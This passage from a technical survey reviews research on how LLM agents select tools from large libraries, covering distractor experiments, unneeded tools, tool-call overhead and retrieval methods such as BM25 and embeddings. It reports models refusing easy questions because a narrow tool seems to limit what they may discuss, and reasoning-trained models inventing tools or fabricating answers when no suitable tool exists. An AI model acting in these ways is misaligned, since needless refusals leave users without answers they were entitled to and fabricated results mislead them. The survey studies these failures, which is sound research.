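The size of the gap is less certain, because some of the 31 points at 20 tools probably come from the scoring. A model's calls had to match a reference answer closely, so a different tool that would have done the job counted against the model. Such substitutes are more common among similar tools. Zhan and colleagues did not filter them out, but Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor did. With that filter, Granite 3.1 8B, a model of about the same size, fell only from 94.5 to 87 percent, though it also faced far fewer distractors.

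The row for 100 tools is also weaker evidence than the rows above it. The researchers skipped requests whose prompts exceeded the context limit, which removed 35 percent of the random lists and 24 percent of the similar ones.

### Graded similarity in ToolMATH

ToolMATH varies similarity in finer steps. Choi and colleagues ran each mathematics problem in three conditions: with only the needed tools, with the needed tools and 5 to 50 distractors, and with distractors alone. They chose the distractors at five levels of similarity. The table covers the problems a model solved with only the needed tools, and shows how many of them it still solved when it also had distractors.

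| Source of the distractors | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Other branches of mathematics | 90.0 | 66.1 | 94.3 |
| 2. Any branch, at random | 89.6 | 67.7 | 94.8 |
| 3. The same branch, at random | 89.4 | 66.8 | 90.3 |
| 4. Most similar descriptions | 90.8 | 77.2 | 89.6 |
| 5. Most shared keywords | 89.6 | 73.0 | 86.9 |

The effect of similar tools varies by model. Only Qwen2.5 7B's results fall with any consistency down the table, as the distractors become more similar. GPT-4o-mini's results are flat, and Llama 3 8B did better with the more similar distractors.

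One likely reason is that choosing the wrong tool does little harm in ToolMATH. GPT-4o-mini solved 57.9 percent of the problems when it had only the needed tools, and still solved 49.8 percent when it had only distractors. Some distractors may also work in place of the needed tool. When two tools had the same name, the researchers added a suffix, as in `solve_linear_a` and `solve_linear_b`, and a model that calls the second instead of the first may still get the right answer.

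Choi and colleagues conclude that the number of dependent steps is the main source of difficulty and that similarity amplifies it. Their detailed results for GPT-4o-mini only weakly support the claim about similarity. On problems with five dependent steps and five distractors, the model scored 74 percent at the lowest level of similarity and 65 percent at the highest. With 50 distractors, it scored 68 percent at both. The scores for the longest problems change in such large increments that they seem to be based on only about 7 to 15 problems.

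ToolMATH is therefore consistent with competition between similar tools, but it shows that the effect depends on what happens after a wrong choice. If a similar tool returns a usable result, or the model can solve the problem without tools, final answers may barely change. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file by mistake can't recover in either of these ways.

### Overlap in real libraries

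Real MCP libraries contain many tools that could compete with one another. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, the written account of the survey Easterbrook and Payne presented, reports that 775 tools shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name, `search`, appeared on 32 of the 1,470 servers, while `get_user` and `execute_query` each appeared on 11. Most servers had four or fewer tools, so much of the overlap arises only when a user connects several servers.

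Identical names are the easier problem, since agent software can detect the clash and add a prefix. But a prefix doesn't indicate when to use one tool rather than the other. Microsoft also lists 23 names related to web search, including `web_search`, `websearch`, `brave_web_search` and `search_google_scholar`. For an ordinary question, the first three may be interchangeable. The last appears from its name to search academic papers, so calling it by mistake could return nothing useful. The survey didn't measure how many wrong calls such names cause.

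Tools can also overlap even when their definitions look nothing alike. If a developer adds GitHub's MCP server to the Magentic-One agent, the agent can work on GitHub through a browser, the command line or the new server. Switching code branches in the browser doesn't switch the branch on the command line, so an agent that alternates between the two may work on the wrong version. A test that picks distractors by the wording of their descriptions could easily miss this kind of overlap.

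### The words that separate two tools

Anthropic's example of two easily confused tools, `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`, shows how much can depend on a few words. Anthropic gives only the names, so the rest of these definitions is invented:

| Part | `notification-send-user` | `notification-send-channel` |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Notify one person privately. | Post a notification that everyone in a channel can read. |
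| Required parameters | `user_id`, `message` | `channel_id`, `message` |

Suppose a manager asks the agent to tell Priya that the company has rejected her expense claim. The words "one person privately" match the request, while "everyone in a channel" rules out the other tool. The parameters also indicate the first tool, since Priya is a user.

If both descriptions read "Send a notification" and both tools took a `target` and a `message`, only the last word of each name would distinguish them. A capable model would probably still choose correctly, but the definitions would no longer specify that one message is private and the other is not. If the names were also changed to `notify` and `send-notification`, the model would have no basis for choosing. Its choice might then depend on the order of the list, and Priya's colleagues could end up reading about her claim.

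Parameter names can also influence the choice. Li and colleagues paired two email tools that differed only in the name of the recipient field. When one tool used `to` and the other `recipient_id`, the five models picked the `recipient_id` tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When that field was named `receiver` instead, they picked the tool in 35 to 51 percent, probably because `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier, while the field needed an email address. In the notification example, a request that gives only the name "Priya" might likewise make a model less likely to pick a tool that asks for a `user_id`, especially if the other tool accepts a plain name.

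Improving only one of the two descriptions could make models overuse that tool. Faghih, Wang and colleagues report in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description can drastically increase how often models use a tool that competes with others. Li and colleagues also found that models tend to prefer tools whose descriptions explain their parameters. Their tools were interchangeable, so the effect may be weaker when only one tool fits the request. Even so, a developer who rewrites one definition should check that models haven't started calling that tool when they need the other.

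### An experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the causes, an experimenter could start with a set of requests and a short tool list for each, then add the same number of tokens in three different forms. Each cause predicts a different result:

| Added to the short list | If only length matters | If only competition matters |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens of unrelated text | Accuracy falls | No change |
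| 20,000 tokens of unrelated tools | Accuracy falls equally | No change |
| 20,000 tokens of similar tools | Accuracy falls equally | Accuracy falls |

The unrelated text should go where the extra definitions would go, so that the needed tool stays in the same place. Repeating every condition with the needed tool at the start, middle and end of the list would measure the effect of position. Scoring should accept any tool that does the job and record tool choice separately from the final answer.

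If *A*₀ is accuracy with the short list, the total loss from similar tools splits into three parts:

*A*₀ − *A*(similar) = [*A*₀ − *A*(text)] + [*A*(text) − *A*(unrelated)] + [*A*(unrelated) − *A*(similar)]

The harm can be divided into the effect of a longer prompt, the effect of having more tools to choose from, even irrelevant ones, and the effect of similarity between tools.

Zhan and colleagues come closest to this design. In their results at 20 tools, the third part accounts for 31 points and the first two together for 9. They had no condition with unrelated text, so they can't divide the 9 points between length and extra options. Du and colleagues measured the effect of unrelated text, but on tasks without tools. GatewayBench and the random distractors in *ToolDreamer* cover the first two parts combined, while Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor left the comparison with irrelevant tools to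 future work. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) instead adds a single unneeded tool to an unchanged question, which barely lengthens the prompt.

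## Do unneeded tools make a model reason or answer worse?

A tool that a question doesn't need can make some models answer much worse, even when it is the only tool they have. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, adding one such tool cut six models' average accuracy from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. Two of the six barely changed, while the worst affected often declined to answer questions they could easily answer without the tool. No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether a model reasons worse as its tool library grows.

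### Scoring the call, the answer and the reasoning

Suppose an assistant has a weather tool, and a user asks what instrument measures wind speed. The model knows the answer, and a forecast won't help. Here are three things it might do:

| What the model does | Tool choice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "an anemometer" without a call | Correct | Correct |
| Calls the weather tool, then answers "an anemometer" | Wrong | Correct |
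| Makes no call and says it can only report the weather | Correct | Wrong |

A test of tool choice can give full marks to a reply that doesn't answer the user. For example, the Berkeley leaderboard's test of irrelevant tools passes any reply that contains no tool call.

A correct answer can also rest on poor reasoning, so measuring the reasoning requires a third kind of score. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems, with and without a tool for running Python code. Using only problems with correct final answers, they compared the written solutions in three ways. An LLM judged which of two solutions had fewer errors, a second measure counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing, and a model trained to grade mathematics scored each step.

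With Python, average accuracy rose from 37.8 to 43.3 percent, but all three measures of reasoning got slightly worse. The share of missing steps rose from 46.2 to 48.8 percent, although a solution can also "miss" reference steps by taking a different valid route. The judge preferred the solutions written without Python in 52.4 percent of comparisons, but this varied by model, and it preferred Claude Opus 4's solutions with Python. Python was useful for these problems, so the result is only weak evidence about unneeded tools, but it shows that answers can improve while the reasoning behind them gets worse.

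### One tool and 500 questions

*When Tools Get in the Way* scores answers, using 500 pairs of questions across ten fields, such as weather, geography, chemistry and currency, with one tool for each field. One question in each pair needs the tool, such as converting 100 dollars to euros. The other is on the same subject but needs only general knowledge, such as the currency code for the euro, and the tool can't supply the answer. Each model answered the general-knowledge questions with and without the tool, and was not told to use or avoid it.

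| Model | Correct without the tool (%) | Correct with the tool (%) | Called the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |

Needless calls explain only a small part of Flash-Lite's drop. With the tool available, it failed 383 of the 500 questions but called the tool only 39 times, so at least 344 failures happened without a call. In one of them, it said it could only provide weather information, although it had correctly named the anemometer when it had no tool. Because Flash-Lite made so few needless calls, a test of tool choice alone would have scored it at 92 percent.

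Llama's failures look different. It called the tool in three quarters of the trials, so needless calls could account for all its wrong answers. On the questions that did need the tool, Llama called it every time but answered correctly only 35 percent of the time, which suggests that it had trouble turning a tool's result into an answer.

The researchers think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may discuss. The results by field fit this explanation. The median model answered 91 percent of the measurement questions correctly, but only 37 percent of the questions on indefinite integrals, for which the tool provided computed definite integrals. Models may take a question so close to the tool's purpose as a request to use the tool, which can't answer it.

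If a model misunderstands what the tool is for, seeing it used properly might help. In another condition, the model first answered the paired question with the tool and then got the general-knowledge question in the same conversation. Of the 1,056 answers that had changed from right to wrong when the tool became available, 410 were right again, but 232 answers that had stayed right were now wrong. Llama and Flash-Lite improved overall, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro got slightly worse. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

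Drops of 34 to 76 points are too large to be chance, but the test has other limits. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, including its own. None of the six models is from 2026, and their results vary so widely that they give little basis for predicting how a newer one would do. Most of the questions are simple recall, such as naming the capital of Australia, so they test whether a model answers at all more than how well it reasons.

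The main limitation for large libraries is that the test gave each model only one tool at a time, so it shows an effect of having a tool available, not of library size. The effect could grow with more tools, but it could also shrink, because a list with tools for mail, maps and mathematics gives a model less reason to treat the weather as the only permitted topic.

### An instruction that recovered most of the answers

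The researchers then added an instruction to the system prompt. The paper's abstract calls it one sentence, but the printed text has four. They tell the model that:

- tools are optional and give access to a narrow set of external information;
- having them doesn't limit its general knowledge or the questions it may answer;
- it should use a tool only when a question specifically requires that information;
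- if the tool doesn't suit the question, it should "answer directly from your own knowledge".

With this instruction, the average score on the general-knowledge questions rose from 63.5 to 88.0 percent, recovering about 70 percent of the loss. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on both kinds of question.

| Model | Tool not needed | With instruction | Tool needed | With instruction |
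|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4 | 93.8 | 98.6 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0 | 83.6 | 35.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

The last two columns show that four models got worse at questions that did need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B gained almost nothing from the instruction, and it called the tool on only 72.4 percent of the questions that needed it, down from 94.4 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8.6 points even though it called the tool as often as before, so the instruction must have changed something else, perhaps how it used the results. Llama and Flash-Lite improved on both kinds of question.

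A developer should therefore test the instruction on the model in use before adopting it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar trade-off with other prompts that reduced tool calls. They also removed calls the model needed, and accuracy fell most on hard tasks.

### Calls that a model doesn't need

An unneeded tool can also do harm when the model calls it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools. The researchers called a problem simple for a model that solved it at least half the time, and complex otherwise. They then let each model choose whether to use Python.

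| Model | Simple, no tool (%) | Simple, with Python (%) | Calls per simple problem | Complex, no tool (%) | Complex, with Python (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 | 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 | 62.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 | 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 79.7 | 0.68 | 16.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.2 | 97.6 | 0.37 | 10.4 | 16.7 |
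| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 | 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 | 8.9 |

On simple problems, the six frontier models in the study lost an average of 6.8 points. Six open models lost an average of 14.5, but two Llama models account for most of that, and the four Qwen models lost only 2.5. On complex problems, most models gained, several by 30 points or more.

The way the researchers sorted the problems exaggerates both effects. If a model solves a problem half the time, chance decides which group the problem lands in. Its score averages 61 percent when it lands in the simple group and 31 percent when it lands in the complex group. A second run without tools would average about 50 percent, which would look like a drop for the simple group and a gain for the complex group. However, this can't explain much of Gemini 3 Pro's 11-point fall, because a score of 98 percent leaves room for few borderline problems.

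The test also doesn't separate the effect of having Python from the effect of calling it. GPT-5.2 called Python in at most a tenth of the simple problems and lost 4.3 points, so anywhere from none to all of the lost answers could have come from problems where it called Python.

In a second test, Zeng and colleagues used the Berkeley leaderboard's irrelevance questions, where none of the available tools fits the request. Frontier models correctly made no call 80.2 percent of the time on average, and open models 62.5 percent. Models therefore often called tools that couldn't help, but the test measured only tool choice, not how many answers these calls spoiled.

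This happens partly because models judge their own abilities poorly. The researchers had Qwen3-8B attempt each math problem 1,024 times without tools. On problems it solved in more than 90 percent of those attempts, it still made an average of 2.2 tool calls when it had Python.

Training may encourage this. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer, a call is worth making only when

*p*(with tool) − *p*(without) > (*λ*/*R*) × (extra cost of the call)

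where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and *λ* is the weight that training gives to cost. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers sets *λ* to zero, so even a one-in-ten-thousand improvement justifies a call. During training of this kind, Qwen2.5 7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem. When the researchers subtracted a small amount of reward for each call, the model made 0.3 calls per GSM8K problem instead of 2.2, and its accuracy stayed at 92 percent. Most of those calls were therefore wasteful, but they did little harm to its answers.

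### What the tool-calling format costs

The tool-call loop can itself lower accuracy. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured this loss, which they call the tool-use tax, by adding one part of the loop at a time. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved in five of their seven conditions.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
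| Ordinary written reasoning | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

All three models did best without tools, except when the calculator returned the answer. Even then, GPT-4.1-mini scored 8 points lower than with ordinary reasoning, so at least some of its errors must have come from how it handled tool calls and their results.

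The researchers attribute the drop of 28 to 54 points between the second and third rows to the tool-calling process, and credit the working calculator with recovering 21 to 28 points. These figures probably overstate both effects, because a useless reply can derail a model that was relying on it, and a real calculator doesn't give such replies. Comparing the second row with the fourth avoids this problem. With a working calculator, Qwen3-4B scored 33 points lower than in the second row, GPT-4.1-mini 10 lower and Qwen3-32B only 3 lower. Most of Qwen3-32B's overall loss came from the format alone.

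The calculator helped so little because the models rarely needed it. Ordinary reasoning was enough for a model to solve 90 to 95 percent of the problems it had solved with the working calculator but not with the useless one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the models scored only 0.6 to 2.5 points lower with search and reading tools than without them.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, tools lowered scores more on the original problems than across the whole set, most of which had distracting sentences added. GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2 percent on the original problems without tools and 75.4 percent with them, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 across the whole set. The other two models also had a wider gap on the original problems. These results cast doubt on the paper's description of the drop as a weakness under distraction. The study also doesn't test the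 effect of crowded tool lists, because the distractors are sentences in the problem text, not extra tools.

The researchers recovered some of the loss with a small classifier that decides, when the model is about to answer, whether it should take another step with the tool first. The classifier and a prompt to reflect after each calculation together raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6 to 74.9 percent on held-out problems. The model scored 82.6 percent on the same problems without tools. GPT-4.1-mini gained less than a point.

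### Reasoning training and missing tools

While the studies above tested how tools affect answers, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested how training for better reasoning affects tool use. For each of 296 tools, they wrote requests that only that tool could fulfill, then withheld it. In one setting the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to say that it couldn't do the task. An LLM judge marked an error if the model invented a tool, misused the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

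| Model | Errors with no tools (%) | Errors with an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 17.6 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.0 | 15.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.4 | 21.3 |

In each family, the reasoning version made more errors. Training Qwen2.5 7B only on grade-school math, without tools, also raised its error rates. The effect was much smaller in the large models than in the 7B model, where training to reason before each call pushed error rates close to the maximum.

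The reasoning step itself may not cause the damage. The two trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B had the same data and rewards, but the reasoning version learned the training task much better, scoring 0.45 against 0.28. It may invent tools partly because it learned more thoroughly that calling tools is rewarded. The two columns also aren't directly comparable, because only the requests in the first setting named the missing tool.

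When the trained model had no tools, telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its error rate only from 90.2 to 87.5 percent. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered it to 55.8 percent, but the model's score on tasks with the right tools fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026), in contrast, added MCP tools to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A reasoning model completed more tasks with the tools, while a version without reasoning completed fewer. The reasoning model made up no tool names, while the other version made up 97, all in two tasks. The right tool was available for most tasks in this test. Reasoning may help a model use tools that fit but still make it more likely to invent one when nothing fits.

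A system that hides tools recreates the second situation whenever its shortlist omits the needed tool. Yin and colleagues measured invented tools and answers, so their results don't show that a long tool list makes reasoning worse.

### The missing test of library size

The direct way to test this is to give a model problems that need no tool, add more and more unneeded tool definitions to the context, and score its solutions. No published study appears to do this, although several come close.

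Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDiana*, compared agents with all their usual tools and with none. They ran two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6, in two agent programs, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Removing the tools raised average accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and test in OpenCode, but lowered it in three of the four in ZeroClaw. In the clearest case, Kimi in OpenCode went from 104 to 116 correct attempts out of 120 on the mathematics. However, it solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once without tools, and all 30 with them.

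The comparison is between all of the tools and none, so it doesn't show the effect of going from ten tools to a hundred. Removing the tools also removed their instructions, and some of the tools, such as one that runs commands, can help with mathematics. The results do suggest that the agent software matters as much as whether tools are present.

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 30 sets of MCP tools on 25 standard benchmarks, most of which need no outside information. Scores fell by 9.5 percent on average and by 10.2 percent on reasoning tasks. The researchers told the models to call tools and counted only the runs in which they did, so the drop reflects calling tools and reading their output, which made the input 3 to 237 times as long. The results therefore don't show whether unused tool definitions harm reasoning.

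Other studies don't isolate the effect of unneeded tools. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares image-handling agents with and without tools, and finds that they often score about as well without them. In *TimeART* and the ToolMATH tests of Choi and colleagues, some of the added tools could help solve the problems.

The claim that large libraries make models reason worse is therefore an inference from the harm caused by a single unneeded tool and from Du and colleagues' finding that unrelated text can lower accuracy even when a model can still find the facts. Neither finding is safe to apply to a current model with a large library. The harm from one tool was close to zero for two of six models, and it mostly affected whether models answered at all. The losses from unrelated text were largest in small or older models. GatewayBench found no measurable loss with 500 unrelated tools,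 but it scored whether agents finished tasks that required tools, not how well they reasoned.

Developers can test this themselves by running a few hundred questions that their agent should be able to answer without tools, with no tools loaded, with a shortlist and with the full library, and comparing the answers. Running each question several times would show whether a difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation.

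## How does a retriever pick the relevant tools for a request?

A retriever scores every tool in the library by how well a text about it matches the user's request, and the model then receives only the top few definitions. This works less well when requests are worded differently from tool definitions, as they often are. On ToolRet, a benchmark with 43,000 tools, the best embedding model in the original 2025 tests put all the needed tools in its top ten for only about a third of requests. Newer methods reduce the mismatch in wording by rewriting tool definitions as likely requests, or requests as likely tool descriptions. When a task needs several tools, scoring them as a set also helps.

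### From library to shortlist

1. Before any request arrives, the software turns each tool's definition into a searchable text and stores it in an index.
2. When a request comes in, the retriever gives every tool a score for how well its text matches the request.
3. The retriever sorts the tools by score and keeps the top *k*, which form the shortlist.
4. The application puts the full definitions of those *k* tools in the model's context, along with the request.

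The text a retriever searches can differ from the tool's definition, because the model never has to read the searchable text. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that indexes about 2,000 tools. The searchable text for each tool contains its name, description and parameters, plus the name and description of its MCP server. The server's description helps when a request mentions a subject, such as payments, but no particular function. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) instead scores the parts of a definition separately.

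*Tool-to-Agent Retrieval* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2025) tested an index that contained both tools and servers. For each step of 95 real-world questions, the retriever had to find the right MCP server among 70, and a match with any of a server's tools counted as a match with the server. It found 83 percent of the needed servers in its top five, compared with 70 and 74 percent for two earlier methods. Across eight embedding models, the result ranged from 80 to 87 percent, so the choice of model mattered less than what the index contained.

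### Matching words

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores a tool by the words its text shares with the request:

score = Σ *IDF* × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b*·*ℓ*/*L*))

The sum runs over the words in the request. For each word, *f* is the number of times it occurs in the tool's text, *ℓ* is the length of that text, and *L* is the average length in the library. The constant *k*₁ limits how much repetition can add to the score, and *b* sets the penalty for long texts. *IDF* gives rare words more weight. For a word that occurs in *n* of *N* texts, it is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)).

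Suppose a user writes, "Move my lunch with Priya to noon and let her know." The agent has the six invented tools below and needs two of them, `update_event` and `send_message`. The BM25 scores are calculated with *k*₁ = 1.5 and *b* = 0.75, ignoring common words such as "my" and "to". The embedding similarities, which the next subsection explains, are made up for illustration.

| Tool | Description | BM25 | Embedding similarity |
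|---|---|---|---|
| `update_event` (needed) | Change the time or place of a calendar event. | 0 | 0.58 |
| `create_event` | Add a new event to a calendar. | 0 | 0.55 |
| `search_restaurants` | Find places for lunch or dinner near an address. | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| `send_message` (needed) | Send a chat message to a user. | 0 | 0.44 |
| `move_file` | Move a file to another folder. | 2.27 | 0.37 |
| `get_forecast` | Return tomorrow's weather for one city. | 0 | 0.12 |

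BM25 ranks `move_file` first because of the word "move" and `search_restaurants` second because of "lunch". Both needed tools score zero because neither one's text shares a word with the request. BM25 does much better when a request contains an exact name, such as `create_pull_request`, or a rare technical term.

### Matching meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. PayPal's system uses 3,072 numbers per text. Texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, even if they have no words in common. The usual measure of similarity between a request's vector *q* and a tool's vector *t* is the cosine of the angle between them:

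cos(*q*, *t*) = Σ *qᵢtᵢ* / (√Σ*qᵢ*² · √Σ*tᵢ*²)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software computes the tools' vectors in advance, so a new request needs only one run of the embedding model and a quick comparison with the stored vectors.

Developers can train an embedding model for tools with pairs of requests and correct tools. If *s*₊ is the request's similarity to the correct tool and each *s*₋ its similarity to a wrong one, training reduces

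−log( *e*^*s*₊ / (*e*^*s*₊ + Σ *e*^*s*₋) )

which raises the correct tool's similarity relative to the others. Wrong tools that resemble the correct one make the best training examples. *MagicSelector* (2026) therefore trains a retriever on random wrong tools first, collects the wrong tools that still score highly, and trains again on those.

In the example, `update_event` is first in the embedding ranking. But `create_event` is second, because it is about the same subject, and `send_message` is only fourth, because most of the request is about lunch.

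In PayPal's tests, BM25 found nothing for the request "send a Slack message to a channel", because the company uses Microsoft Teams and no tool description mentions Slack. The embedding search found `teams_send_message`.

### Recall at *k* and full coverage

Recall at *k* is the share of needed tools that appear among the top *k*:

recall at *k* = (needed tools in the top *k*) / (needed tools)

Full coverage, which many papers call completeness, is 1 if the top *k* contains every needed tool and 0 otherwise. Researchers average recall and full coverage over many requests. In the example, an embedding shortlist of three tools has a recall of one half and a full coverage of 0, while a shortlist of four tools has a score of 1 on both.

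Full coverage matters more than recall when an agent can't finish a task with only some of its tools. It can also be much lower, because each additional tool is another chance for a miss. With 85 percent recall and independent misses, a retriever finds all the tools for a three-tool task only 61 percent of the time (0.85³). *Tools Are Not Islands* (Hong, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an embedding model with a recall at 3 of 68.6 percent but full coverage of only 39.7 percent on ToolBench, a collection of thousands of web APIs.

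### Merging and reranking

Many systems use both BM25 and embeddings. Adding the scores would usually let BM25 dominate, since its scores have no fixed maximum and a cosine never exceeds 1. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only a tool's position in each list:

score = 1/(60 + BM25 rank) + 1/(60 + embedding rank)

A tool gets no score from a list that doesn't include it. In the example, `search_restaurants` scores 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 and `move_file` scores 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318. `update_event` ranks first in the embedding list but has no keyword match, so it scores only 1/61 = 0.0164 and falls to third. `send_message` drops from fourth to fifth. Merging favors tools that appear in both lists, which hurts here because both keyword matches are misleading.

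PayPal's system picks a shortlist of five from 15 tools on each list, so a tool ranked tenth on one list can still make the shortlist if it ranks high on the other. The shortlist included a suitable tool for 43 of 45 test requests. This is encouraging for a system in daily use, but Saha and colleagues counted some near substitutes as correct and left out four requests that none of the company's tools could fulfill.

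A reranker can then reorder the best candidates. An embedding model processes the request and the tool separately, while a typical reranker processes them together, which lets it compare details but makes it too slow to run on a whole library. *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not* (2026) tested reranking on 70 actions, with requests worded differently from the tools' texts. BM25 ranked the right tool first for 51.2 percent of requests and in the top five for 81.9 percent. Reordering those five put the right tool first for 60.2 percent of requests with one reranker and 69.9 percent with another. Qwen3-4B, a small LLM, chose the right tool from the same five 77.7 percent of the time.

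None of these second steps could have scored above 81.9 percent, because a reranker can't recover a tool that isn't among its candidates. In large libraries, missing candidates are often the main problem. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) found that about 70 percent of its misses on ToolRet happened because BM25's top 15 didn't include the right tool. Embeddings raised recall at 15 from 54.9 to 62.5 percent on the benchmark's tools, but the right tool ranked first only about 1 percentage point more often, so reranking lost most of the improvement.

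### Why good document retrievers do poorly with tools

Users state a goal, while developers describe a function and its parameters, so a request may share few words with the tools it needs. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolRet to measure how much this matters, using 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools from more than 30 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording between requests and their needed tools averaged 0.06, compared with 0.11 to 0.34 for requests and documents in ordinary search benchmarks.

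Shi and colleagues scored retrievers by nDCG at 10, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the needed tools are near the top of the list. BM25 scored 22.3, and ColBERT, a neural retriever that does well at document search, scored 19.5. The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8, and its top ten results included every needed tool for 32 percent of requests. One reranker raised its score to 35.5, but another lowered it to 28.9.

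Adding an instruction to each request that describes what the needed tools do, such as turning audio into accurate transcripts, raised NV-Embed-v1's score from 33.8 to 42.7 and BM25's from 22.3 to 36.5. GPT-4o wrote these instructions, and real users rarely provide such descriptions. The gain suggests that wording causes much of the difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that a deployed retriever would score this well.

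*Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on nearly all of the same requests, using longer tool texts. The table shows full coverage at ten tools, meaning how often the top ten results include every tool a request needs, averaged over ToolRet's three groups of tools: web APIs, code functions and customized apps.

| Retriever | Only the labeled tools count (%) | Equivalent tools also count (%) |
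|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| NV-Embed-v1 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 46.7 | 52.0 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 51.2 | 54.2 |

Tool-Embed-4B, an embedding model trained on tools, has the best overall result but still misses at least one needed tool for nearly half of the requests. For web APIs, which make up most of the library, its full coverage is 42 percent even when equivalent tools count. BM25's full coverage rose from 22 to 40 percent although its formula is fixed, so much of the increase must come from changes to the test. The table therefore doesn't show how much retrievers have improved since 2025.

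The last column addresses a weakness in ToolRet. For a request about historical events on a given date, the benchmark accepts only one tool, although at least four others in the library do the same job. Zhu and colleagues used LLMs to look for such substitutes and found at least one for 68 percent of the steps in the requests. They didn't run the tools, so some of the substitutes may not work. Accepting more answers can raise a score but can't lower it. Shi and colleagues defend accepting only one tool, arguing that similar tools often differ in ways that matter, such as whether a news search can filter by language.

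Training a retriever on tools helps, but part of the gain may not carry over to other libraries. Tool-Embed-4B scores 7.2 nDCG points higher than the untrained Qwen3-Embedding-4B when only the labeled tools count as correct, but 3.8 points higher when equivalent tools also count. Part of the gain therefore comes from learning which of several equivalent tools the benchmark accepts. In *STUN-Bench* (2026), a trained retriever found 97.4 percent of the needed tools it had not seen in training when they came from its own benchmark, but only 0.5 percent in an independent collection. *Tool Graph Retriever* (2025) attributes the large lead of a similar model, ToolBench-IR, on ToolBench to training that fitted it to that benchmark's unusual text format. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* found that ToolBench-IR did slightly worse than general-purpose embedding models on ToolRet.

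### Writing likely requests for each tool

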